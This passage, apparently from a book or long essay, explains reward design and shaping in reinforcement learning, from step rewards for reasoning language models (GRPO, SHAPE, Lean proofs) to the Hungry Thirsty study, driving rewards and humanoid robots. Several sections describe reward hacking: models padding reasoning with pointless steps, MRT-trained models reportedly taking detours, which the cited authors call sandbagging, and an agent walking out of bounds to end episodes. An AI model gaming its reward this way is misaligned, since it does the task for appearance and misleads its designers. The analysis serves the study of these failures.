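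Training a language model to reason involves the same choice between sparse and shaped rewards as training a robot. The model often writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. An outcome reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This reward is easy to write for mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, but it gives no information about which steps helped.

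A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times. It then compares the reward r for each answer with the average for the group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If one of four answers is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer scores 1.73 and the others −0.58. GRPO applies each answer's score to every token (a word or part of a word) in that answer, so it reinforces any detours in the correct answer and discourages any good steps in the wrong ones. If all four answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

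Rewarding each step gives the model earlier feedback. The scores often come from a process reward model, a second neural network trained to judge reasoning steps. Adding up those scores can favor a long wrong solution over a short correct one. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each valid step earns 0.1. A correct solution in five steps earns 1.5, while a wrong one with twenty valid but pointless steps, such as restating the question, earns 2.0. The model can keep raising its reward by adding more of these steps without solving the problem, as the boat did by circling.

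Using the average score per step as the reward removes the advantage of length but still encourages padding. If the four steps of a real argument score 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 0.7. Adding ten trivial steps that each score 1.0 raises it to 0.91.

Rewarding each step by the change in a potential Φ avoids both problems. Suppose Φ is the model's chance of reaching the correct answer from its current point, and there is no discounting. A step that restates the question leaves Φ unchanged and earns nothing. If the model takes a wrong turn and then recovers, the penalty when Φ falls cancels the reward when it rises back.

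DeepSeek decided against using reward models that score each reasoning step for R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. Its paper on R1 gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned model that scores steps leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates training. For reasoning problems, DeepSeek relied mainly on rules that check the final answer.

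### A potential measured by sampling

In *SHAPE*, Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) built a step reward that doesn't need a second network to judge the steps. They divided each piece of reasoning into eight or sixteen segments, cutting where the model was uncertain about the next token. At each boundary, they had the model stop and answer immediately, repeating this several times. The potential Φ is the share of those answers that are correct.

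Nobody has to write this potential, but measuring it takes computing time. Using eight segments instead of one increased the computing time for training by about 17%. The measurement is also rough. With eight sampled answers, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points for a state with a true success rate of 50%.

The score for a segment is

A = R + 0.3 × (γΦ(next) − Φ(current))

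where R is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The bracket has the form of potential-based shaping, except that γ depends on the length of the segment. It falls from 1 for the shortest segments to 0.9 for the longest. If a segment raises Φ from 5/8 to 7/8, the bracket is 0.25 with γ = 1 and 0.16 with γ = 0.9. A long segment that leaves Φ at 7/8 gets −0.09, so padding lowers the score.

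Ai and colleagues deliberately gave up the invariance guarantee because the best policy under an outcome reward may be long-winded, and they wanted to change which policy is best. They claim only "task consistency", meaning that any correct solution earns more total reward than any wrong one.

The proof of this guarantee sums the scores of all segments, so it counts the reward for a correct answer once per segment. If that reward counts only once, the guarantee fails in the paper's own worst case with sixteen segments. A correct solution whose potential stays at 1 until it drops to 0 at the very end would earn 0.25, while a wrong solution could earn up to 0.30. Such a drop is unlikely in practice, but the guarantee depends on counting the reward once per segment.

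Three small models were trained and then tested on five sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy and average tokens per answer. MRT (Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning) is an earlier method that also rewards progress.

| Model | Outcome reward only | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
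| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

Training with SHAPE gave accuracy about three percentage points higher than training on outcomes alone, and produced answers that were 23% to 32% shorter. MRT had already achieved more than half of that reduction in length.

As Ai and colleagues describe it, MRT gives each segment of a correct solution a bonus proportional to 1 − Φ(current), whatever happens to Φ next. This can reward detours. Suppose one correct solution has potentials of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 at four boundaries, so the gaps between these and 1 add up to 1.3. Another solution that takes a wrong turn but still reaches the correct answer might have potentials of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Its gaps add up to 2.5, so it earns nearly twice the bonus.

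Ai and colleagues call this sandbagging. As evidence, they report that the share of segments with a falling potential spiked sharply several times late in MRT's training, but declined steadily with SHAPE. Unstable training could also produce such spikes, so they are weak evidence that the model had learned to take detours for the bonus. Any such detours had a limited effect on length, because MRT's answers were still 14% to 24% shorter than those of models trained on outcomes alone.

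The length penalty can cause the opposite failure. When Ai and colleagues let γ fall as low as 0.7, raising Φ from 5/8 to 7/8 in a long segment scored −0.01, so the model lost reward for making progress. Performance collapsed, which they attribute to the model cutting its reasoning short. Irpan heard of a similar case from a coworker who was training an agent to navigate a room. The agent was often penalized and rarely succeeded, so it learned to end the episode by walking out of bounds.

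### Steps that a program can check

DeepSeek's first two objections mostly don't apply to formal proofs. Lean is a program that checks proofs written in its own language as a series of commands, called tactics, so it is clear where each step begins and whether it is valid. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) used Lean's checks to train language models that write whole proofs.

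If a proof succeeds, every tactic in it gets a reward of 1. If it fails, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and each one from the error onwards gets −0.1. Kim and Yun subtract the success rate of the group of proofs from these rewards, so failing at an easy theorem is penalized more than failing at a hard one. They add the result to the usual GRPO score, but only for the first token of each tactic, which normally names the tactic.

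They tested the models on two sets of problems, with 64 attempts at each problem. On MiniF2F, STP-Lean solved 56.7% before this training, 57.9% after training on outcomes alone, and 59.2% after training on outcomes and tactics. On ProofNet, the figures were 19.1%, 19.0% and 19.0%. The tactic rewards therefore added about one percentage point on MiniF2F and nothing on ProofNet, though they took almost no extra work, since Lean was already checking the proofs.

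Kim and Yun also tried giving each tactic credit for later rewards in the proof, as reinforcement learning usually does. They found this unstable, and the model solved 57.5% of the MiniF2F problems, slightly fewer than when it was rewarded for outcomes alone.

Kim and Yun relate their rewards to potential-based shaping, using the chance of completing the proof as the ideal potential, but say they don't claim invariance. Their rewards can't satisfy the conditions for invariance, because the same tactic in the same state gets 1 if the rest of the proof works and −0.05 if a later tactic fails. They show that the rewards along any one proof equal differences in some potential, but this is true of any rewards. Invariance requires a single potential that gives a state the same value in every proof that passes through it.

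Lean also doesn't check whether a valid step is useful. In an attempt at a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the trained model substituted nine pairs of numbers into an equation and then used a tactic that can't handle this kind of problem. Only that last tactic counts as an error. The substitutions didn't advance the proof, but each gets only the small penalty for a valid step in a failed proof.

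### Rewarding good reasoning only when the answer is right

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, score the reasoning as a whole. They wrote criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding unnecessary branches and justifying each step. A language model then applied these criteria to about 103,000 pairs of solutions, all with correct answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on its judgements. The reward for an answer is

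r = v × (0.8 + 0.2q)

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the quality score, between 0 and 1. A correct answer therefore earns between 0.8 and 1. A wrong one earns nothing, so the model gains nothing by padding it with valid steps.

Unlike the SHAPE and Lean designers, Zhang and colleagues claim that their reward preserves the set of optimal policies, although they don't use a potential. Taken literally, that claim is too strong. Two correct answers that earned the same under the outcome reward may now earn 0.85 and 0.95, so a policy that always gives the first is no longer optimal. The formula does ensure that the best policy under the new reward answers correctly, provided that the model can learn to answer every question correctly. If it can't, the new reward may favor a less accurate policy with higher quality scores. For example, being right 80% of the time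 with a perfect quality score earns 0.80, while being right 90% of the time with the lowest score earns 0.72.

Each of the three models scored, on average, 2.0 to 3.9 percentage points higher than when trained with the outcome reward alone, both on five science and general reasoning benchmarks and on five mathematics benchmarks.

The researchers also replaced their quality score with one from ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, a reward model that judges individual steps. This raised the averages by 0.2 to 2.8 points and increased the computing time for one model by 18%, compared with 11% for their own reward model. This is mild evidence against DeepSeek's pessimism about step-level reward models. But in this formula the step scores counted only when the answer was correct, so the model could not collect them for a wrong one.

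GRPO can also magnify a small reward for quality. If every answer in a group is correct, the outcome reward alone gives them all a score of zero. Suppose the quality reward is added, and half of them earn 0.90 and the other half 0.92. The mean is 0.91 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the scores are −1 and +1, the same as if half the answers had been wrong. On questions the model already answers reliably, a small error in the quality reward can therefore affect training as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer on harder questions.

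## Thirty experts design a reward with four numbers

Published projects seldom report how many rewards their designers tried and threw away. Booth, Knox and colleagues observed this process for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) by asking thirty people trained in reinforcement learning to design a reward for a small task while thinking aloud. The reward had only four numbers, yet about half of the participants submitted one whose best policy fails in the hardest version of the task.

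### A grid with food and water

The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a grid of four by four or six by six squares, with some walls. Food is in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. Drinking at the water ends its thirst, but at each later step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

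The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so the designer chooses four numbers, in this order:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

The sparse reward is [0, 0, 1, 1], which adds up to the task metric, and every algorithm that participants could choose was able to learn from it. The best policy is also simple. If thirsty, the agent goes to the water and drinks; otherwise, it goes to the food and eats. A participant could have written the sparse reward in a few minutes, or a controller, apart from the part that finds a route around the walls. Only a shaped reward, such as one with a bonus for not being thirsty, was hard to get right.

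The grid is small enough for a computer to calculate the best policy for any reward, without trial and error. Booth and colleagues calculated it for the sparse reward and for each participant's reward, using the discount factor the participant chose. They ran both policies for 100 episodes and compared the number of steps without hunger. If the totals matched, the reward was valid for that layout. A reward that is valid in all twelve layouts, one for each way of placing food and water in different corners, encodes the task. This test detects a faulty reward even if the participant's own agent failed for another reason, such as too little training.

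### What the experts submitted

The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, seventeen PhD students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. All had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. While an agent trained, graphs showed the task metric and the return from the participant's own reward. The first twelve participants struggled with the larger grid, so the researchers gave the other eighteen the smaller one.

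All but one of the participants shaped the reward, and on average they tried 4.1 different rewards. Shaping was less foolish than it looks. The agents with the highest cumulative performance won their designers a $10 bonus, and a reward for quenching thirst can help an agent learn sooner. But many of the shaped rewards were valid only when the food was near the water:

| Grid | Valid with food and water close together | Valid with food and water far apart |
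|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 10 of 12 (5 steps apart) | 4 of 12 (16 steps apart) |
| 4 × 4 | 15 of 18 (3 steps apart) | 10 of 18 (9 steps apart) |
| Both | 83% | 47% |

Some participants may never have seen the hard case, where the food and water are at opposite corners. The software picked a new layout at random for each agent, and a third of the layouts are of this kind, so someone who trained only three agents, the minimum, had about a 30% chance of missing them. But the instructions said the corners were random, so a careful participant could have checked the hard case on paper.

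The participants had only an hour, most were students, and the study used a single toy task. Professionals with several weeks might do better. But the Lego reward had about thirteen numbers, and its designers couldn't calculate the best policy to check their work. Hungry Thirsty also comes with an exact task metric, which Booth and colleagues note is itself often hard to specify.

### Why drinking forever earns more than eating

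One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and avoiding thirst is better than avoiding hunger. The participant therefore chose the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. But Booth and colleagues found that the best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. The agent never eats, so it scores zero on the task metric.

A rough calculation, ignoring discounting, shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance in the smaller grid, and the agent gets there without becoming thirsty. It can then eat for ten steps on average, and becomes thirsty on the last of them. The whole trip earns the following:

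| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat, not thirsty | 9 | 9 × 1.0 = 9.0 |
| Eat, and become thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × (−1.0) = −9.0 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 29 | 2.65 |

This is about 0.09 per step. An agent that only drinks is always hungry, and thirsty on about one step in eleven, so it averages (10 × 0.3 − 1)/11, or 0.18 per step. If constant drinking prevents thirst altogether, it averages 0.3. Drinking earns at least twice as much per step as a successful trip. Most trips also fail, because an agent that becomes thirsty on the way has to turn back, and the chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or 39%. With those failures included, commuting between food and water averages about −0.08 per step.

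The nine points lost on the walk back cancel the nine points gained from eating. Another participant noticed this during the session and said the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too large because the agent would receive it on the way back to the water.

When the food is only three steps away, the same calculation gives about 0.32 per step for commuting, which is more than drinking earns. A second participant's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], shows the same reversal. Booth and colleagues report that it is valid when food and water are in adjacent corners but not when they are in opposite ones, so a designer who tested only adjacent corners would have missed the problem. By the rough calculation, drinking earns 0.45 per step under this reward, while commuting earns 0.62 over three steps and 0.39 over nine.

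### Ranking states instead of adding up rewards

Most participants (83%) at some point chose numbers by ranking how good it is to be in each state. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. The agent maximises a sum over the episode, so the effect of each number depends on how many steps the agent can spend in that state. The first participant ranked being hungry but not thirsty as the second-best state. The agent can stay in that state almost indefinitely, but it has to leave the best state whenever it gets thirsty.

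Knowing this doesn't always prevent the mistake. The participant who submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] had warned that an agent rewarded for being hungry but not thirsty would collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food, yet the submission gives 0.5 for that state. Whether 0.5 is too much depends on the distance to the food and the chance of becoming thirsty, so a designer has to do the arithmetic or test the hard layouts.

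The participant's ranking was a reasonable judgement of how promising each state is. An agent that isn't thirsty can go and eat, while one that has just eaten but is thirsty must first walk to the water. But this kind of judgement belongs in a potential function rather than in the reward. Suppose the designer keeps the sparse reward and uses −1.0, 0.3, −0.35 and 1.0 as the potentials of the four states, with γ = 0.99. An agent that stays hungry but not thirsty then receives 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.003 per step, instead of 0.3. By the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, the best policy is still the one that eats as often as possible, provided that the potential is zero when the episode ends.

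### A good reward for one algorithm

Designers who use trial and error test a reward with a particular combination of algorithm and settings, so the reward may work well only with that combination. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but predicts poorly on new data. By their definition, a reward is overfitted if another reward does worse in the combination the designer tested but better on average across a wider range of combinations.

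To measure how much the combination matters, they let each of the four numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1. Excluding rewards that obviously favour staying at the water left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, the method that corrects a table of action values. They repeated the training with a different discount factor or learning rate (how far each correction moves an estimate), and ranked the rewards each time by the agents' score on the task metric.

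The rankings had almost nothing in common. The researchers compared them using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of rewards, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they agree on half:

| Change of setting | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 | about 53% |
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 | about 52% |
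| Discount factor from 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 | about 56% |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 | about 56% |

So if one reward beats another with a discount factor of 0.99, it has only slightly more than a 50% chance of also doing so with 0.8. The reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1.0, 0.5] is an extreme case. Over the course of training, agents using it averaged 50 of the 200 steps without hunger with a discount factor of 0.99, but only 5 with 0.5.

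These correlations somewhat overstate the problem. Chance differences between training runs would lower them even if the settings stayed the same, especially among the many rewards that work about equally well or badly. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best for a given reward, so some of the reordering comes from a change in the task. But the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best, and its correlation is just as low.

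Agents trained on the reward [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] did well with all three discount factors, averaging between 49 and 54 steps without hunger. This reward depends only on hunger, so it gives no hint about water. It is the sparse reward multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05 at every step. Since all episodes have the same length, its undiscounted return ranks policies in the same order as the task metric. It did worse with the higher learning rate, scoring 27 against 38 for the best reward at that setting.

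The researchers also took 107 rewards that participants had written during their sessions and tested each one with Q-learning and three standard neural-network algorithms (DDQN, PPO and A2C). For five of the six pairs of algorithms, Kendall's tau was between −0.08 and 0.13. It was 0.25 for PPO and A2C, both of which did best with the plain sparse reward.

### Did the experts overfit?

The researchers trained DDQN, PPO and A2C, with standard settings, on every reward each participant had tried. They counted a participant's final choice as overfitted if, with any of the three algorithms, a discarded reward beat it by at least 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, or four steps per episode. By this measure, 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted. This excludes the other eight of the thirty experts, who had tried only one reward or had submitted one that was invalid even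 in the easy layouts. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

This criterion is easy to meet, since a single better result with any algorithm is enough. When Booth and colleagues averaged the scores across the three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted. The scores are also noisy. In the comparison of algorithms, one reward averaged 232,055 with DDQN over ten runs but only about 139,000 over thirty further runs. The researchers had chosen it for its extreme result, but the drop of 93,000 still far exceeds the 20,000 they required. They also replaced each participant's algorithm with standard versions, so they showed that a discarded reward did better elsewhere, but not that the final choice had done better in the participant's own set-up. The evidence that overfitting can happen, from the study with 5,196 rewards,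 is stronger than this evidence of how often experts do it.

Overfitting makes it harder to compare algorithms fairly. Suppose a team tunes a reward for several weeks using its own algorithm, then trains a rival algorithm on the same reward and gets a lower score. The rival may be worse, or the reward may just suit the team's algorithm. The same doubt arises when researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it helps. Booth and colleagues recommend writing one reward to define the task and another as a setting of the learning algorithm, which its users can tune. This makes comparisons fairer but takes more work, since each algorithm may need its own shaped reward.

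### How practitioners design rewards

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 people who had designed a reward in the past year, at two universities and in the AI research divisions of two large companies. Twenty-two had used trial and error on their most recent reward. Fifteen had started from a reward that someone else had written, which is risky if it was tuned for a different algorithm. Only ten had started by specifying a measure of performance.

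Thirteen respondents had changed the reward because an agent's performance levelled off too low, and seven had changed it to remove a loophole. This fits Irpan's impression that agents get stuck more often than they exploit a faulty reward, though the sample is small. Eighteen judged a reward by watching the trained agent, and only two by working out what example behaviours would score. The second method needs no training, and it would have exposed the rewards that favoured drinking forever.

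### Driving rewards that favour a crash

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied this method to published work. They reviewed nineteen papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and determined the full reward for ten of them, mostly by writing to the researchers. All eight teams that described how they designed their reward had used trial and error.

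One of their eight checks compares two drives that anyone would rank the same way. In the first, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the second, it stays parked. A sound reward should give the parked car the higher return. The original reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h gained. It deducts up to 0.00002 for collision damage, up to 2 for being on the pavement and up to 2 for being in the wrong lane. On a trip of one kilometre, Knox and colleagues estimate these returns:

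- crash halfway, in the wrong lane, at 60 km/h: 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 = 501
- stay parked: 0
- arrive safely: 1,000 + 3 = 1,003

The crash therefore scores 501 points higher than staying parked. Of the nine rewards that allowed this comparison, seven scored the crash higher, although one of those was for a racing game, where a crash does no real harm. By the researchers' classification, all seven included shaping rewards and the other two did not.

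Every term in the CARLA reward is a change in some quantity, such as distance or speed, so without discounting the whole reward has the form of potential-based shaping. But when the crash ends the episode, the car keeps the 500 points for the distance it has covered. Setting the potential to zero at the end, as Grześ recommends, would cancel those points, but it would also cancel the 1,000 points for a safe arrival, so every drive would score zero. The designers would then have to decide what arriving and crashing are worth, which the shaping terms determine in the original reward.

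Passing the first check isn't enough. One of the two rewards that passed was for crossing an intersection. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A car that crosses in four seconds gets 0.8, one that crashes halfway gets −10.1, and one that waits out the 20-second limit gets −1. If p is the chance of crossing safely, driving is better than waiting when

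p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × (−10.1) > −1

This holds when p is above 83%. The best policy under this reward is therefore to drive even if the car crashes once for every five safe crossings. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American teenager.

A much larger penalty would express the right preference, but it could make learning harder. An agent that still drives badly would correctly learn that it is better not to move, and might never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it as the agent gets better.

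In the slide deck *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox sketches a procedure for designing a reward from outcomes. The designer lists the fewest outcomes that separate success from failure, such as arriving, crashing and the time taken, gives each a weight, and adjusts the weights until the reward ranks outcomes, and gambles between them, as people would. If arriving is worth 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50, a trip with a 10% risk of crashing averages 4 points and so ranks above staying parked. People would rather stay parked, so the weights need to change. Knox stresses that there are no established best practices yet. The procedure doesn't address how to learn from the resulting reward, and for that he recommends an optional, separate shaping reward.

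### A written reward as evidence

Another response is to accept that designers make mistakes and change how the agent interprets the reward. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed, the agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as the definition of it. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind:

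P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × J)

Here J is the expected true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. If β is 1 and two possible written rewards have J values of 5 and 3, the designer is about seven times (e²) as likely to write the first. The agent uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one.

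In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer trains a robot on maps with dirt and grass and forgets that it may encounter lava. Suppose the true reward for a square of lava could be −10, 0 or 10. All three values lead to the same behaviour on the training maps, which contain no lava, so the written reward is equally good evidence for each. On a new map, the robot can cross one square of lava or take a detour that costs 2 points. If it averages the three values, lava counts as 0 and the robot crosses. They instead have the robot plan for the worst case, so it takes the detour.

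In simulated grids, robots that used this method entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when the designer's sensors had no category for lava. They did worse when the reward depended on a program that had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target. One drawback is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things, such as a pot of gold. The researchers expect that the robot will need to ask the designer more questions.

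Booth and colleagues see the rewards that were valid only in some layouts as support for this approach. Suppose a designer tested [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] only with food and water three steps apart. The agent goes back and forth between them, as it would under the sparse reward, so either reward could plausibly describe what the designer wants. When the food is nine steps away, the two rewards lead to different behaviour, and the agent has a reason to ask the designer before it settles at the water.

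The method is less suited to a reward that already fails where the designer tested it, because it treats the resulting behaviour as evidence of what the designer wants. It also assumes that designers' errors are essentially random, whereas most of the experts made the same error by ranking states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned to study such systematic errors, and Booth and colleagues suggest building them into the inference. An agent designed to account for this error might treat the four numbers as a ranking of states instead of adding them up.

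## Robots that walk and play football: tuned rewards and scripted controllers

The experts who designed rewards for Hungry Thirsty could have written a good controller in minutes. Scripting a humanoid robot to run, turn, kick a ball and get up after a fall is much harder. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a shaped reward to train small humanoids to play one-against-one football. The robots walked 181% faster and turned 302% faster than under a scripted controller. This result is the strongest evidence against the claim that a reward is as hard to write as the policy.

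### A reward without a term for turning

The robot, a Robotis OP3, is 51 cm tall and has twenty motorised joints. The policy sets a target angle for each joint forty times a second. Haarnoja and colleagues trained it in simulation and then ran it on real robots without further training.

| On the real robot | Scripted controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
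| Turning speed | 41° per second | 163° per second |
| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s |
| Ball speed, kicking from a standing start | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s |
| Ball speed, kicking after a run-up | not possible | 2.77 m/s |

The reward described far less behaviour than the policy learned. It had no term for turning quickly, but the agent learned to spin by pivoting on the corner of one foot, which the researchers say would be hard to script. The reward also did not describe how to defend, but when an opponent had the ball, the robot first walked into the path between the ball and its own goal. Some robot football teams write this tactic by hand.

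The scripted baseline was weak, however. It plays back a fixed pattern of joint movements and doesn't react if the robot starts to tip, so it has to move cautiously. Cook's two-neuron bicycle controller, by contrast, continuously responds to the bicycle's lean. Haarnoja and colleagues tuned the baseline's step length, step angle and step time on a real robot, but its kick and get-up movements had no parameters to tune.

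They also cite stronger scripts. Bestmann and Zhang optimised controllers of the kind leading robot football teams use, and reached a walking speed of 0.45 m/s and a turning speed of 115° per second on a simulated OP3 with unrealistically powerful motors. The learned policy is only 27% faster than that at walking and 42% faster at turning. Neither comparison includes model-based predictive control, which plans movements with a physical model and which the researchers call the state of the art for humanoids. The learned policy was also less reliable at turning. The robot fell in 3 of 13 trials with the learned policy and in none of 10 with the script.

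### Training in stages

In the final stage of training, a goal earned 1,000 points and conceding one lost 1,000. The other terms applied at every step:

- 0.1 times the robot's forward speed, and 0.05 times its speed towards the ball, in metres per second
- up to 0.02 for staying upright
- minus 0.01 times the torque at the knees
- minus up to 1 for walking at an opponent less than a metre away
- minus 0.5 for lying on the ground, leaving the pitch or entering the goal area

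The points for progress can't compete with a goal the way hovering competed with stacking for the Lego arm. With the discount factor of 0.99, an agent that walked upright towards the ball forever would collect about 11 points. A goal is worth more than that if the agent can score within about 11 seconds.

When Haarnoja and colleagues trained the agent from scratch with a reward for goals alone, it rolled along the ground to the ball and knocked it in with a leg. When they added shaping rewards and a penalty for lying down, it learned to get up but then stood still.

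The reward weights may explain why standing still was attractive. Walking towards the ball at full speed earns about 3.4 more points per second than standing. A fall loses the robot about 19 points, even if it gets up in 0.93 seconds, as the trained robot does. A robot that doesn't score therefore does better by standing still unless it can walk for five or six seconds between falls. Early in training, it falls more often than that and takes longer to get up.

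The researchers therefore first trained two separate policies. One learned to score against an opponent that fell over at once and stayed down. The other learned to get up by moving through a series of target poses. They then trained a single agent on the full game against earlier copies of itself, encouraging it to imitate the getting-up policy when it was on the ground and the scoring policy when it was upright. They stopped encouraging imitation once the agent's expected return passed a threshold, so that it could improve on both policies.

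The target poses came from the robot's scripted controller for getting up. The learned policy was much faster than that script, but the designers needed the script to train it.

Other parts of the reward came from failures on real robots. Energetic kicks and strides broke gears in the knees, so the designers added the torque penalty. The robots leaned forward to walk faster, which worked in simulation but made the real ones fall, so the designers rewarded an upright posture. They set the weights through an "extensive hyperparameter search" but didn't report how many versions they tried. One training run for the scoring policy alone took 158 hours.

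Removing individual reward terms had effects that would have been hard to predict. Without the reward for forward speed, the scoring policy never learned. Without the reward for approaching the ball, that policy learned more slowly at first but ended up slightly better, while the full-game agent ended up slightly worse.

### Eleven terms for running

A reward for running can be longer than one for football, even though running involves no ball or opponent. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) lists every reward term and weight for a simulated MIT Humanoid. The policy controlled ten leg joints and had to follow commands for speed and direction.

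| Term | Weight | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Match the commanded velocity | 10 | Standing still, or running at the wrong speed |
| Match the commanded turning rate | 5 | Drifting off course |
| Change in joint targets | −0.001 | Jerky movement |
| Change in that change | −0.0001 | Rapid shaking |
| Torque | −0.0001 | Wasted effort |
| Torque near the motors' limits | −0.01 | Demands the motors can't meet |
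| Joints near their limits | −10 | Legs bent as far as they will go |
| End of episode | −100 | Falling, spinning out of control, legs colliding |
| Upright body | 5 | Leaning |
| Body height near 0.6 m | 2 | Crouching |
| Legs symmetrical and pointing forward | 1 | Twisted or lopsided gaits |

Only the first two terms describe the task. Jeon and colleagues treat the last three as shaping rewards and the other six as general constraints on how the robot moves.

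The weights aren't a guide to how much each term matters, because the quantities have different units. The velocity reward is

10 × exp(−error²/0.5)

so a robot that runs 0.5 m/s too slowly earns 6.1 points per step. The penalty for changing the joint targets has a weight of only 0.001, but it multiplies the square of a rate. If all ten targets move by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, in one step of a hundredth of a second, the penalty is 1 point. If they move by 0.3 radians, it is 9 points, nearly as much as a perfect velocity match earns. A designer who doubles the weight to stop a slight tremor may therefore also stop the robot from taking a quick step to save itself.

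Newer rewards have the same form. *HORIZON* (2026) lists fourteen terms for a legged robot, with weights from −5 for the wrong body height to −0.00000025 for joint acceleration. *FT-WBC* (2026), on legged robots that also handle objects, rewards foot placement based on a rule from the scripted controllers of Marc Raibert's running machines.

### Rescaling the weights

Jeon and colleagues trained the running robot with the first eight terms alone, then with the last three added in one of two forms. Direct shaping rewards the robot at every step for being in a good state, such as being at the right height, while potential-based shaping rewards it only for changes in how good its state is. They trained ten agents for each version.

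All three versions reached similar performance within 1,000 policy updates. The potential-based version learned only slightly faster and scored only slightly higher on the eight basic terms. Its results varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 without shaping.

Without shaping, the robots ran with their legs turned inward, probably because this helped them avoid falling early in training, and they often failed in fast turns. Both forms of shaping corrected this. By the invariance theorem, a potential can't remove a gait that is optimal for the basic terms. Since the robots trained with potential-based shaping scored higher on those terms, the inward legs look like a suboptimal gait that the agent got stuck in, like the simulated cheetah that travelled on its back.

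Potential-based and direct shaping differed most clearly when the researchers added one shaping reward at a time and varied its weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Performance held up far better with the potential-based rewards. With large weights, direct shaping made the robot neglect the task, and the reward for an upright body hurt performance most. At ten times its tuned weight, that reward gives up to 50 points per step, while matching the commanded velocity gives at most 10. A runner has to lean into turns, so a robot rewarded mostly for being upright runs badly.

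Jeon and colleagues did not use the exact formula from the theorem. They found that training was more stable if they left the discount factor out of the shaping reward, as Grześ and Kudenko had reported in 2009. The effect of this change is easy to calculate:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

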